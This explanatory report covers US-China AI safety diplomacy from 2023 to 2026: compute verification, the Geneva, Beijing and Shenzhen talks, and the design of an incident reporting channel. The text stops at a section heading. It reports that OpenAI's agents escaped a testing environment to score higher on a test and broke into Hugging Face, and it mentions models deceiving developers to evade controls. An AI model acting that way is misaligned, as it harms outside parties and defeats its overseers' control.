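# AI safety channels with China and the verification of compute and model training

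## What AI training consists of and why two rivals might want to check it

Verifying AI training means checking whether a country or company is keeping its promises about the AI models it builds, without relying on its word. The United States and China, whose companies train most of the world's most capable models, have not yet made each other any promises about training. In September 2026 they agreed only to an official dialogue on AI and a line for reporting incidents. But many of the people who build the models now want governments to be able to slow the work down together, which two rivals can hardly do unless each can see what the other is doing. Whether they could see it depends on how developers make a model and what equipment they need.

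### From raw text to a working model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It is stored as a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. Training is the process of setting these weights, and inference is running the finished model to get answers. Both use compute, the processing power of specialised chips such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series.

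Training starts with pre-training, which begins with random weights. The training program takes a stretch of text, has the model predict the next fragment of a word, compares the prediction with what follows, and slightly adjusts the weights to make the right answer more probable. After trillions of fragments, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning. Thousands of chips share this calculation and must constantly exchange results, so developers usually put them in a single building or campus and connect them with very fast cables.

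Meta used up to 16,000 H100 chips to train Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024. Each chip draws up to 700 watts, so together they could draw about 11 megawatts around the clock for weeks, roughly the average consumption of 9,000 American homes. Cooling and networking use additional power, and the largest training runs have grown a great deal since. The staff is relatively small, made up of researchers and engineers who prepare the data and design the run, and technicians who replace failed chips.

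After pre-training, a model can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant. To fix that, developers begin post-training by training it on examples of good answers, many of them written by paid contractors. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as repairing a faulty program. A grader, which may be a person, another model or an automatic test, scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of the chips used in reinforcement learning generate attempts, which is the same operation as inference, and they need updated weights only occasionally. A developer can therefore spread this work over several sites more easily than it can spread pre-training.

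Post-training used to take very little compute. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3 model of December 2024 on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Pre-training took about 2.66 million chip-hours, and post-training took only about 5,000. Developers have since moved a much larger share of their compute into reinforcement learning, because it makes models better at mathematics, programming and long tasks.

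Inference needs the least equipment per copy of a model but the most in total, because a company with many customers runs a great many copies. One copy of a large model runs on a server or a small group of servers, anywhere with power and a network connection. Power use rises and falls with demand, and few people are involved beyond the data-centre staff. AI companies also run their models internally to write code and carry out experiments for the next model.

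A large pre-training run is the easiest part of a rival's AI work to detect. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect because so much of it is inference. A finished model is almost impossible to detect because its weights fit on a handful of hard drives, and copying them leaves nothing for an outsider to see.

### Why the chips are the part to check

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by the independent scientists on the UN Scientific Advisory Board, bases the case for checking compute on five properties. First, training a frontier model requires a lot of compute, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, about a millionfold increase. Second, compute sits in large clusters that are hard to hide. Third, outsiders can measure it, in chips or in operations per second. Fourth, suppliers can withhold it. Fifth, very few firms make it, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures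 about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

Code, data and ideas have almost none of these properties. An engineer can carry a training method across a border in her head. The last property is the least certain for China, because Huawei is working to build a supply of AI chips that does not depend on Taiwan.

Counting chips shows how much someone could train, but much less about what they are training and nothing directly about how dangerous the result is. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, even developers cannot reliably verify many properties of their own models, because the methods for examining a model's inner workings are not good enough. The Board considers a shorter list of things checkable now or soon, including the amount of compute, its location, its split between training and inference, the origin of training data, and whether a developer followed an agreed testing procedure.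 It also notes that renting data-centre capacity in a third country would get around any check tied to location.

Specialists disagree about how far the technology could go. The Board gathered estimates of what it would take to build checks into the chips themselves that are good enough for use between states. The most optimistic estimate was two years and tens of millions of dollars, but some experts think it can't be done at all, so the estimates have no sensible midpoint to plan around.

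### Verification, and three things people confuse with it

The UN Scientific Advisory Board defines verification as "the ability of a party to attest to the actions of another party". In an agreement between states, verification is how one side checks whether the other is keeping a commitment.

A government without such means has to rely on trust, going ahead because it expects the other side to behave. Transparency means disclosing information, as a company does when it publishes a safety report. Readers cannot tell from the report alone whether it is true or what it leaves out, and the Board holds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Enforcement is the response to a violation once it is discovered, from a complaint to cutting off chips. Even a perfect verification system could catch a violation that no one is able to do anything about. With compute, verification and enforcement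 are harder to separate, because whoever controls the supply of chips can also withhold them, as the United States already does through its export controls on China.

Verification always means checking a particular claim. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives some examples: that a given set of chips is doing only inference, that the model running on them is one that has passed certain tests, or that a training run is using the agreed code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds equipment for such checks, which is a reason to be somewhat sceptical of its confidence that they are possible. The examples are still useful because each claim would need different instruments to check. The firm also wants any scheme to hide model weights and customer data from the inspector, and neither government would open its data centres without that protection.

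Negotiators can limit an arms control treaty to promises that other countries are able to check. As The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* recounts, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground, because other countries could not detect underground tests from a distance. The same opinion piece expresses doubt that anyone can do this for AI, because a data centre training its own successor looks, from outside, "exactly like one answering questions about recipes". That is probably about right for a satellite, but it is less clear for an inspector with instruments inside the building. Power meters and monitors on the network cables can record how the chips draw electricity and exchange data, though they cannot record the computation itself.

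### How far behind China is

The size of the American lead limits what the United States can do alone. If American companies are six months ahead, they can slow down by about six months before a Chinese developer catches up. A longer slowdown requires China to slow down too, and someone has to check that it does.

In May 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, wrote that Chinese efforts "trail closely" behind the frontier. It blamed distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's, and evasion of export controls. Anthropic thought Washington and its allies might be able to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by 2028 if they acted against both. The company competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for these controls, so it has reasons to describe the gap as narrow but possible to widen. In September the analyst Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has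 Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that two American companies dominate the frontier and that China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the Western position.

Neither of these is a measurement, partly because it is hard to decide what to measure. Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that one country could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while the other has AI running in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other. For an agreement on training, the relevant gap is between the two countries' best models. That gap was real but contested in late 2026, and Anthropic's wording implies that it was then shorter than the year or two the company hoped for.

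### The letter and the essay

This was a specialist topic for years, but it became a practical one in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading advocate of fast development, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

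A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories the next day, and the number later reached 1,386. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They worry that automated AI research, in which models do the work of building better models, will advance capabilities faster than anyone can learn to understand or control them. They ask Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The signatories want a way to slow development in case it is needed, but as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, they are not calling for a pause.

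The statement never uses the words "China" or "verification." Its closest reference to China is a sentence saying that "each company—and country—is under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Amodo takes the phrase about technical tools to mean verification technology. That is a fair reading, since nobody can control the pace of a rival's work without some way of observing it, but the signatories did not commit to any particular method. One of them, Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort "works only if it is done internationally" and that a bad implementation could make matters worse.

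In September, Amodei (2026) named China in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic unilaterally committed to doing. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would seek as much common ground as they can with authoritarian governments, while "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

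For that last step, Amodei set out four possible agreements with China. According to The New Indian Express, they start with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and end with a full pause. The third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build their successors. Amodei models it on SALT, the Cold War talks that capped American and Soviet missile numbers. The newspaper reasonably objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody has built an instrument to measure the speed of self-improvement. Amodei concedes that limits on inputs may be "gameable". According to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*, he also thought a global pause "unlikely" and expected that it would be difficult to give a global standards body "real teeth".

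He attached conditions, which the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists as restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to China, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) summed up the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and praised the White House for setting up the incident line with Beijing. By then he was calling a stop or pause in AI development, the top rung of his own ladder, "both infeasible and undesirable".

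Amodei's figures support verification more strongly than his prose does. In his September essay, he wanted a slowdown to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities. Anthropic, his company, had said in May that America might secure a lead of one to two years by 2028 if it acted, with Chinese developers close behind in the meantime. So by Anthropic's account, the United States could not safely gain that much time by itself in 2026. It would have to widen its lead first or get China to slow down as well.

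### "Whoever wins AI, wins"

Donald Trump rejected the slowdown. The New Indian Express quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Amodei shares much of this view. Bauschard quotes him agreeing with Bessent that "a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger", partly because China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. In the November sequel, Amodei said "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

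This is a strong argument against slowing down alone but a weaker one against slowing down together, because a working check is supposed to remove that fear. Axios describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. Governments face a similar problem.

Whether verification helps depends on the kind of race the rivals are in. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, summarised in The New Indian Express, models a race between two players. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control of the technology, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists at all. Verification helps in the region of the model where both players would rather pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In another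 region, both prefer to race, and even a perfect view of the other side's data centres would change nothing. In a third, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The more a government believes that the winner takes everything, the fewer the conditions under which any agreement is rational. So if Trump and Bessent mean what they say, better monitoring will not bring them to negotiate, though a greater fear of losing control might.

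Beijing has its own reasons for suspicion. The state-run Global Times, as Alberto quotes it, called Amodei's plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety and Washington to cut off China's chips, so the suspicion is understandable. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to the Straits Times, suggests basing talks on what both countries stand to lose instead. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were about to take a permanent lead, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort while they still could. Chinese leaders who feared such a lead would want proof that American companies had really slowed down, which satellite pictures of their data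 centres would not provide.

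## The official talks between Washington and Beijing, 2023 to 2026

American and Chinese leaders first agreed to official talks on AI in November 2023. Diplomats call such talks Track 1 because the participants speak for their governments. Track 2 talks are between academics and former officials, who cannot commit their governments to anything. In three years, the Track 1 talks have produced a statement about nuclear weapons, a dialogue that goes by two names, and a promise to set up an incident channel, which each government would use to warn the other of serious events involving AI.

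### Woodside and Geneva

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start the talks on 15 November 2023, at a summit in Woodside, California. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, announced the agreement in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), which is two sentences long and gives no agenda. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about wanting an emergency line for AI between the two capitals.

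Officials met in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led the American team, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* lists China's science and industry ministries, its economic planning agency and its internet regulator in supporting roles. Brookings calls the meeting a "mismatch" because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials.

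China Daily reported that both sides described the meeting as "constructive". But four people who were there later told the Los Angeles Times that the large American delegation had arrived with high hopes and wanted to discuss runaway AI, meaning systems that escape human control. The Chinese officials, they said, dismissed this as academic and quickly turned to American export controls on chips, which Beijing saw as another attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally view" any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap".

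The newspaper does not say which delegation its four sources belonged to, and the former officials it names are all American. Geopolitechs gives an account more favourable to Beijing, in which China treated the AI dialogue as one part of steadying the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. If so, the Chinese officials were not changing the subject when they raised chips, since export controls were already a major AI dispute between the two countries. Brookings also says the Geneva talks focused on military uses of AI, which does not fit well with a meeting about runaway systems, though both could have come up. None of these accounts mentions an agreement. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from an American government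 research centre, calls the results of the talks "modest".

### A statement in Lima, then two years without talks

In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries when Asia Society wrote about the coming dialogue in 2026.

The Los Angeles Times describes it much more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which includes the sensors that detect an attack, the software that sorts the warnings and the networks that carry orders. Under Asia Society's wording, a country could use AI in all of these and still honour the statement, provided a person made the final decision. An outsider would find it very hard to check even that, because the decision takes place inside each country's most secret systems.

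Sullivan called the statement "a breaking of the seal" and urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but he found them "far more laissez-faire" and not particularly interested. The Geneva channel and the State Department post behind it both ended with the change of government. Asia Society blames this mainly on how the channel was staffed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks on the subject.

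### Beijing, May 2026

The subject came up again because of Anthropic's Mythos model, which people in government and industry regarded as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into the systems of governments, banks and hospitals. Anthropic restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions before Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. A senior American official said the White House wanted a communication channel on AI, but that its form and formality were "yet to be determined".

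Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they saw a winner-takes-all race. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, doubted that China was as uninterested in the frontier as its officials claimed. He thought Chinese developers understood the risks well and were behind because they lacked compute. The newspaper also describes a pattern in which Beijing wins concessions by saying it is behind. It cites China's entry into the World Trade Organization and an Obama-era agreement on cybersecurity, both of which Washington came to think had disadvantaged American companies. This pattern is a good reason to be careful with any deal that limits what each side may build, but it matters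 less for an emergency line, which gives both sides the same thing.

On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed at the summit to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Malay Mail (2026) noted that this confirmed an earlier statement by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. American media had reported three AI topics for the summit, which The Wire China lists as unexpected behaviour by AI systems, autonomous weapons, and the misuse of open-source tools by groups outside any government. Neither government confirmed the list, and none of the topics concerns how much AI either country trains.

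Expectations were modest on both sides. A Chinese expert quoted in the newsletter aisafetychina called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested narrower work, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation, joint exercises and a way to communicate about incidents. In July, after Reuters reported that the dialogue would open in September, the consultant Paul Triolo predicted that the first meeting might settle some basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. The Americans had been the worried side in Geneva, but Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters, in a report carried by ThePrint, that the Chinese side was worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough.

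### New York and Washington, September 2026

The two sides first met for the new dialogue in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade talks. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one, accompanied by Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in one sentence and names no AI specialist on either side. China's commerce ministry called it the "first dialogue" on AI under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The earlier talks in Geneva involved different officials and took place under a different arrangement.

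Hürriyet Daily News reported in *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* that the officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats. Bessent focused on the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Diplomats and security officials had run the talks in 2024, but economic officials now ran them. The change gave the dialogue senior leaders who were already meeting regularly, but it also tied AI safety to tariffs and chips.

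Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. The American list is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), whose AI passage appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list is Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

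| | American text, quoted by The Korea Times | Chinese text, published by Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
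| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

Apart from the terminology, the two texts are nearly identical, which suggests that officials negotiated the wording together. Both use "next" for the November exchange, so both governments seem to count the New York exchange as the first.

The channel is for "SI incidents" because Trump prefers "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence". He thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake", and he wants all American documents to use the new term. Superintelligence usually means AI that is far more capable than any human, so a literal reading could exclude every AI accident so far, which the White House clearly does not intend. The White House said that both sides had agreed to the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reported,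 and continued to write "AI". Using two names will do no harm in a communiqué, but a working procedure would need a single definition of what it covers. Neither text defines an incident, and Berkowitz says it was unclear which events would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

AI was seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta. According to a separate paragraph, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued the working groups because they could help keep disputes from escalating.

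### What Bessent expected from November

In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the new dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

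The testing exchange was new, since neither September text had mentioned it. Bessent said that he expected it, but not that China had agreed to it. Officials can exchange practices by describing how they test for, say, help with making biological weapons, without either side running a test on the other's models or seeing the results. Such an exchange would still give technical staff a reason to meet, and they would need to understand each other's methods before attempting any joint testing.

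A week later the meeting had not yet taken place, and public statements did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

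### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Bessent and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, sat with Trump. Bloomberg noted, in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, that their departments had helped draft the latest chip restrictions. The official running the AI dialogue for the United States was therefore also responsible for some of the measures China most resented.

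The only official text in the first days after the meeting was Chinese. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This was Xi's view of what should happen, but Bloomberg, reporting before the United States had published its own account, read the Chinese account as a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI. The Chinese text is firmer about an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", which the two sides agreed to map out, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). That plan may or may not include AI.

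Trump went further the next day in Washington, telling reporters that he and Xi had agreed on AI safeguards and saying "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would slow American companies and help China. Nobody had explained what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Euronews' headline on the day of the summit, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), had given nearly the opposite impression. The two reports are consistent if Trump objects to worldwide rules but would accept a deal between two countries. This is a guess, though it would fit his liking for personal deals.

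Xi's sentence about human control does not mention the military. Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview he gave a narrower version, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports both versions, which would have different effects. The broad one would rule out a missile defence system that fires automatically at incoming rockets, while the narrow one would probably allow it. The narrow one would also require little change, because either country would be very unlikely to launch a major operation in 2026 without a human order.

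If Bessent's account is accurate, the leaders went further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the evidence for Shenzhen is weaker. So far, it consists only of Bessent's description on television, in two versions, of what both presidents are supposed to have said.

It is also unclear whether the dialogue held its November exchange. The Korea Times took the September wording to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent's speech can be read the same way. Reports by Bloomberg, Reuters and NPR after the summit mention neither a separate session of AI officials nor an exchange of testing practices. The leaders' conversation may have counted as the exchange, officials may have met without publicity, or, as of 21 November, the session may still have been to come. The New York meeting was the only session of the dialogue that either government had clearly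 announced by then.

### Miami and the deadlines around it

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit of large economies. Trump is hosting the summit at his Doral resort in Miami, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. It is the obvious occasion to agree on specifics for the "joint guardrails", although Trump announced no timetable for them.

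Trade will compete for the leaders' attention. China's suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expires in late November, and the wider trade truce runs out on 10 January. A new Congress also takes office that month, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group told Bloomberg that Democrats were signalling they would push for stricter controls on advanced AI chips. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures over the latest restrictions. Because the AI dialogue is now part of the trade mechanism, a collapse of the truce could end the dialogue too.

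On the other hand, the truce gives Beijing a reason to keep talking. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop the "spiral of additional export controls" and that Trump was Xi's "best option" for doing so. If the Chinese government shares this view, it will probably go to Miami whatever it believes about runaway AI. Its officials may also seek access to chips in exchange for cooperation on safety, but Bessent says the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models is for American companies to keep their lead.

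### Why the talks stall and what revives them

Export controls can't fully explain the failure in Geneva, though Sullivan's remark about traps shows why they are the most common explanation. In November 2026 Washington tightened the controls three days before a summit, China protested, and the leaders met anyway. By then Beijing had a trade truce to protect and hoped to influence the American president. In Geneva, the Americans had mainly offered to discuss a danger that the Chinese officials considered theoretical.

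The two governments have also taken the danger seriously at different times. American officials took it seriously in 2024, when Chinese officials did not, and the Trump administration then lost interest just after the leaders had reached an agreement in Lima. Mythos alarmed both governments at once, and within weeks the two leaders agreed to start a new dialogue, although its first session was not held for another four months. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public in July, after the Beijing summit, so it did not restart the talks, but it gave officials a concrete example of what an incident channel might be for. Planning on a new scare before every round would be unwise. Remler may also be right that Chinese officials understood the danger all along and played it down to strengthen their position. If so, demonstrating the risk would change their public statements more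 than their demands.

The dialogue also depends heavily on individuals. The Geneva arrangement lapsed when the Americans who ran it left office, and its successor relies on Bessent, He Lifeng and the friendship between the two presidents. A channel run by civil servants, with a written procedure and a fixed calendar, would be more likely to survive an election. By 21 November 2026 neither government had published such an arrangement.

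Nearly every step forward has come from a meeting of the two countries' leaders, in Woodside, Lima, Beijing and Washington. Between those meetings, officials are publicly known to have discussed AI at only two sessions, one in Geneva and one during a round of trade talks in New York. Presidents can quickly agree that machines should stay under human control, but two sessions in three years give officials very little time to define an incident, compare testing methods and work out what an inspector would be allowed to see.

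## Setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents, but two months later they had published almost nothing about how it would work. EconoTimes reported that Bessent described it as a direct way for either government to quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own models. He had earlier said that Washington was proposing notices for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Neither government's September text adopted that national security threshold.

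By 21 November the two governments had not said publicly how they would learn of incidents from their companies, who would staff the line, what a message must contain or how the receiver would know it was genuine. They had set no deadline, and had not said what the receiver could ask or what could stay secret. The only guidance on any of these points comes from researchers' proposals and the experience of older hotlines.

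### Which events trigger a notice

Paul Triolo, the consultant, proposed the lowest threshold. He told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital's computers and forcing it to close. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI. She said anything affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

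The choice of trigger affects which incidents get reported. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents took control of Hugging Face servers, obtained credentials and downloaded private code, but there were no reports of injuries or outages of essential services. If the servers had been in China, the incident would have called for a notice under Triolo's trigger but probably not under Chan's. In *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response. Officials could disagree about whether the Hugging Face incident met that definition while the agents still had access to the servers.

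The proposals work better as steps of escalation. Technical staff could notify each other of any cross-border break-in, ministries could step in when there is serious harm, and officials would alert leaders only when something like a nuclear system is involved. A low threshold for the first step would produce many minor notices, which is partly an advantage because Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency traffic to keep the channel in working order.

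Deciding whether the channel should cover deliberate acts is harder. Elmgren and Koh would send clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels, while Sisson's second category includes deliberate attacks. In the first hours nobody knows whether an incident is an accident or an attack, so a channel that accepts only accidents would be unavailable when the two sides most need it. It has to accept notices marked "cause unknown". Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found no working criteria anywhere for when an AI incident should go beyond national handling, so there is no established standard to copy.

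### How a government finds out

Triolo thinks both governments would first have to make their big AI companies report serious incidents at home. Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, that the companies do not currently supply the information a reporting channel would need. The companies' duties under American and Chinese law differ widely.

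| Law | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | No specific duty for AI companies | None |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, to the state's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours |
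| China's cybersecurity incident rules, in force since November 2025 | Network operators, to the cyberspace regulator, or to sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure | 4 hours, or 1 hour for critical infrastructure, above a set level of damage |

None of these rules fits an escaped agent well. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI could have argued that the Hugging Face incident did not qualify. The Chinese rules require much faster reporting, but they are written for the operator whose own network is damaged, so a Chinese lab whose agent broke into a server abroad might have nothing to report.

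Other measures only partly fill the gap. Lee and Hedlin note that the White House accord on superintelligence commits companies to finding and fixing safety problems, but not to reporting them to a regulator. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways to report incidents but has no regulatory powers, and bills in Congress have stalled. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a May 2026 policy in China requires developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents. Lee and Hedlin say oversight there is split among several agencies, and many of the best technical people work at private institutes with no power to inspect a company's logs.

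Company reports would also miss some incidents. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* gives the example of state-run influence campaigns that left no signal in any developer's systems and that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected.

Elmgren and Koh would set up the channel now rather than wait for domestic reporting to mature. That seems right, but the victim's government will then often hear of an incident before the government of the country where the agent is running does. Governments therefore need to be able to use the channel to ask about incidents as well as to admit them.

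### Hotlines that worked and lines that went unanswered

Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's messages. They used a teleprinter rather than a telephone because written text gave translators time and left less room for misunderstanding. Operators exchanged test messages every hour to find faults before a crisis. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were heading to the area to help the ship. An AI channel would similarly let one side explain an alarming event before the other misread it.

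The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the two countries agreed to create in 1987, handle more routine business. Duty officers in each capital exchange notices in fixed formats, so the receiving side knows what each field means before translating the notice. A notice of a missile launch, for example, gives the planned date, launch area and expected impact area. Because agreements required these notices, the staff got constant practice. When Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, it stopped sending the treaty's notifications but said it would keep announcing missile launches under an older agreement.

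The lines between the United States and China have a much worse record. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. The two defence ministries have their own telephone link, but a call on it requires 48 hours' notice. China did not use it during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the balloon incident of 2023.

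Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, says that no one in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. Beijing also uses silence to show displeasure. Washington and Moscow were enemies too, but their hotline operators could receive a message, or send a routine one, before their governments had decided on a position, so hostility alone can't explain the difference between the two channels.

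### Who staffs each end

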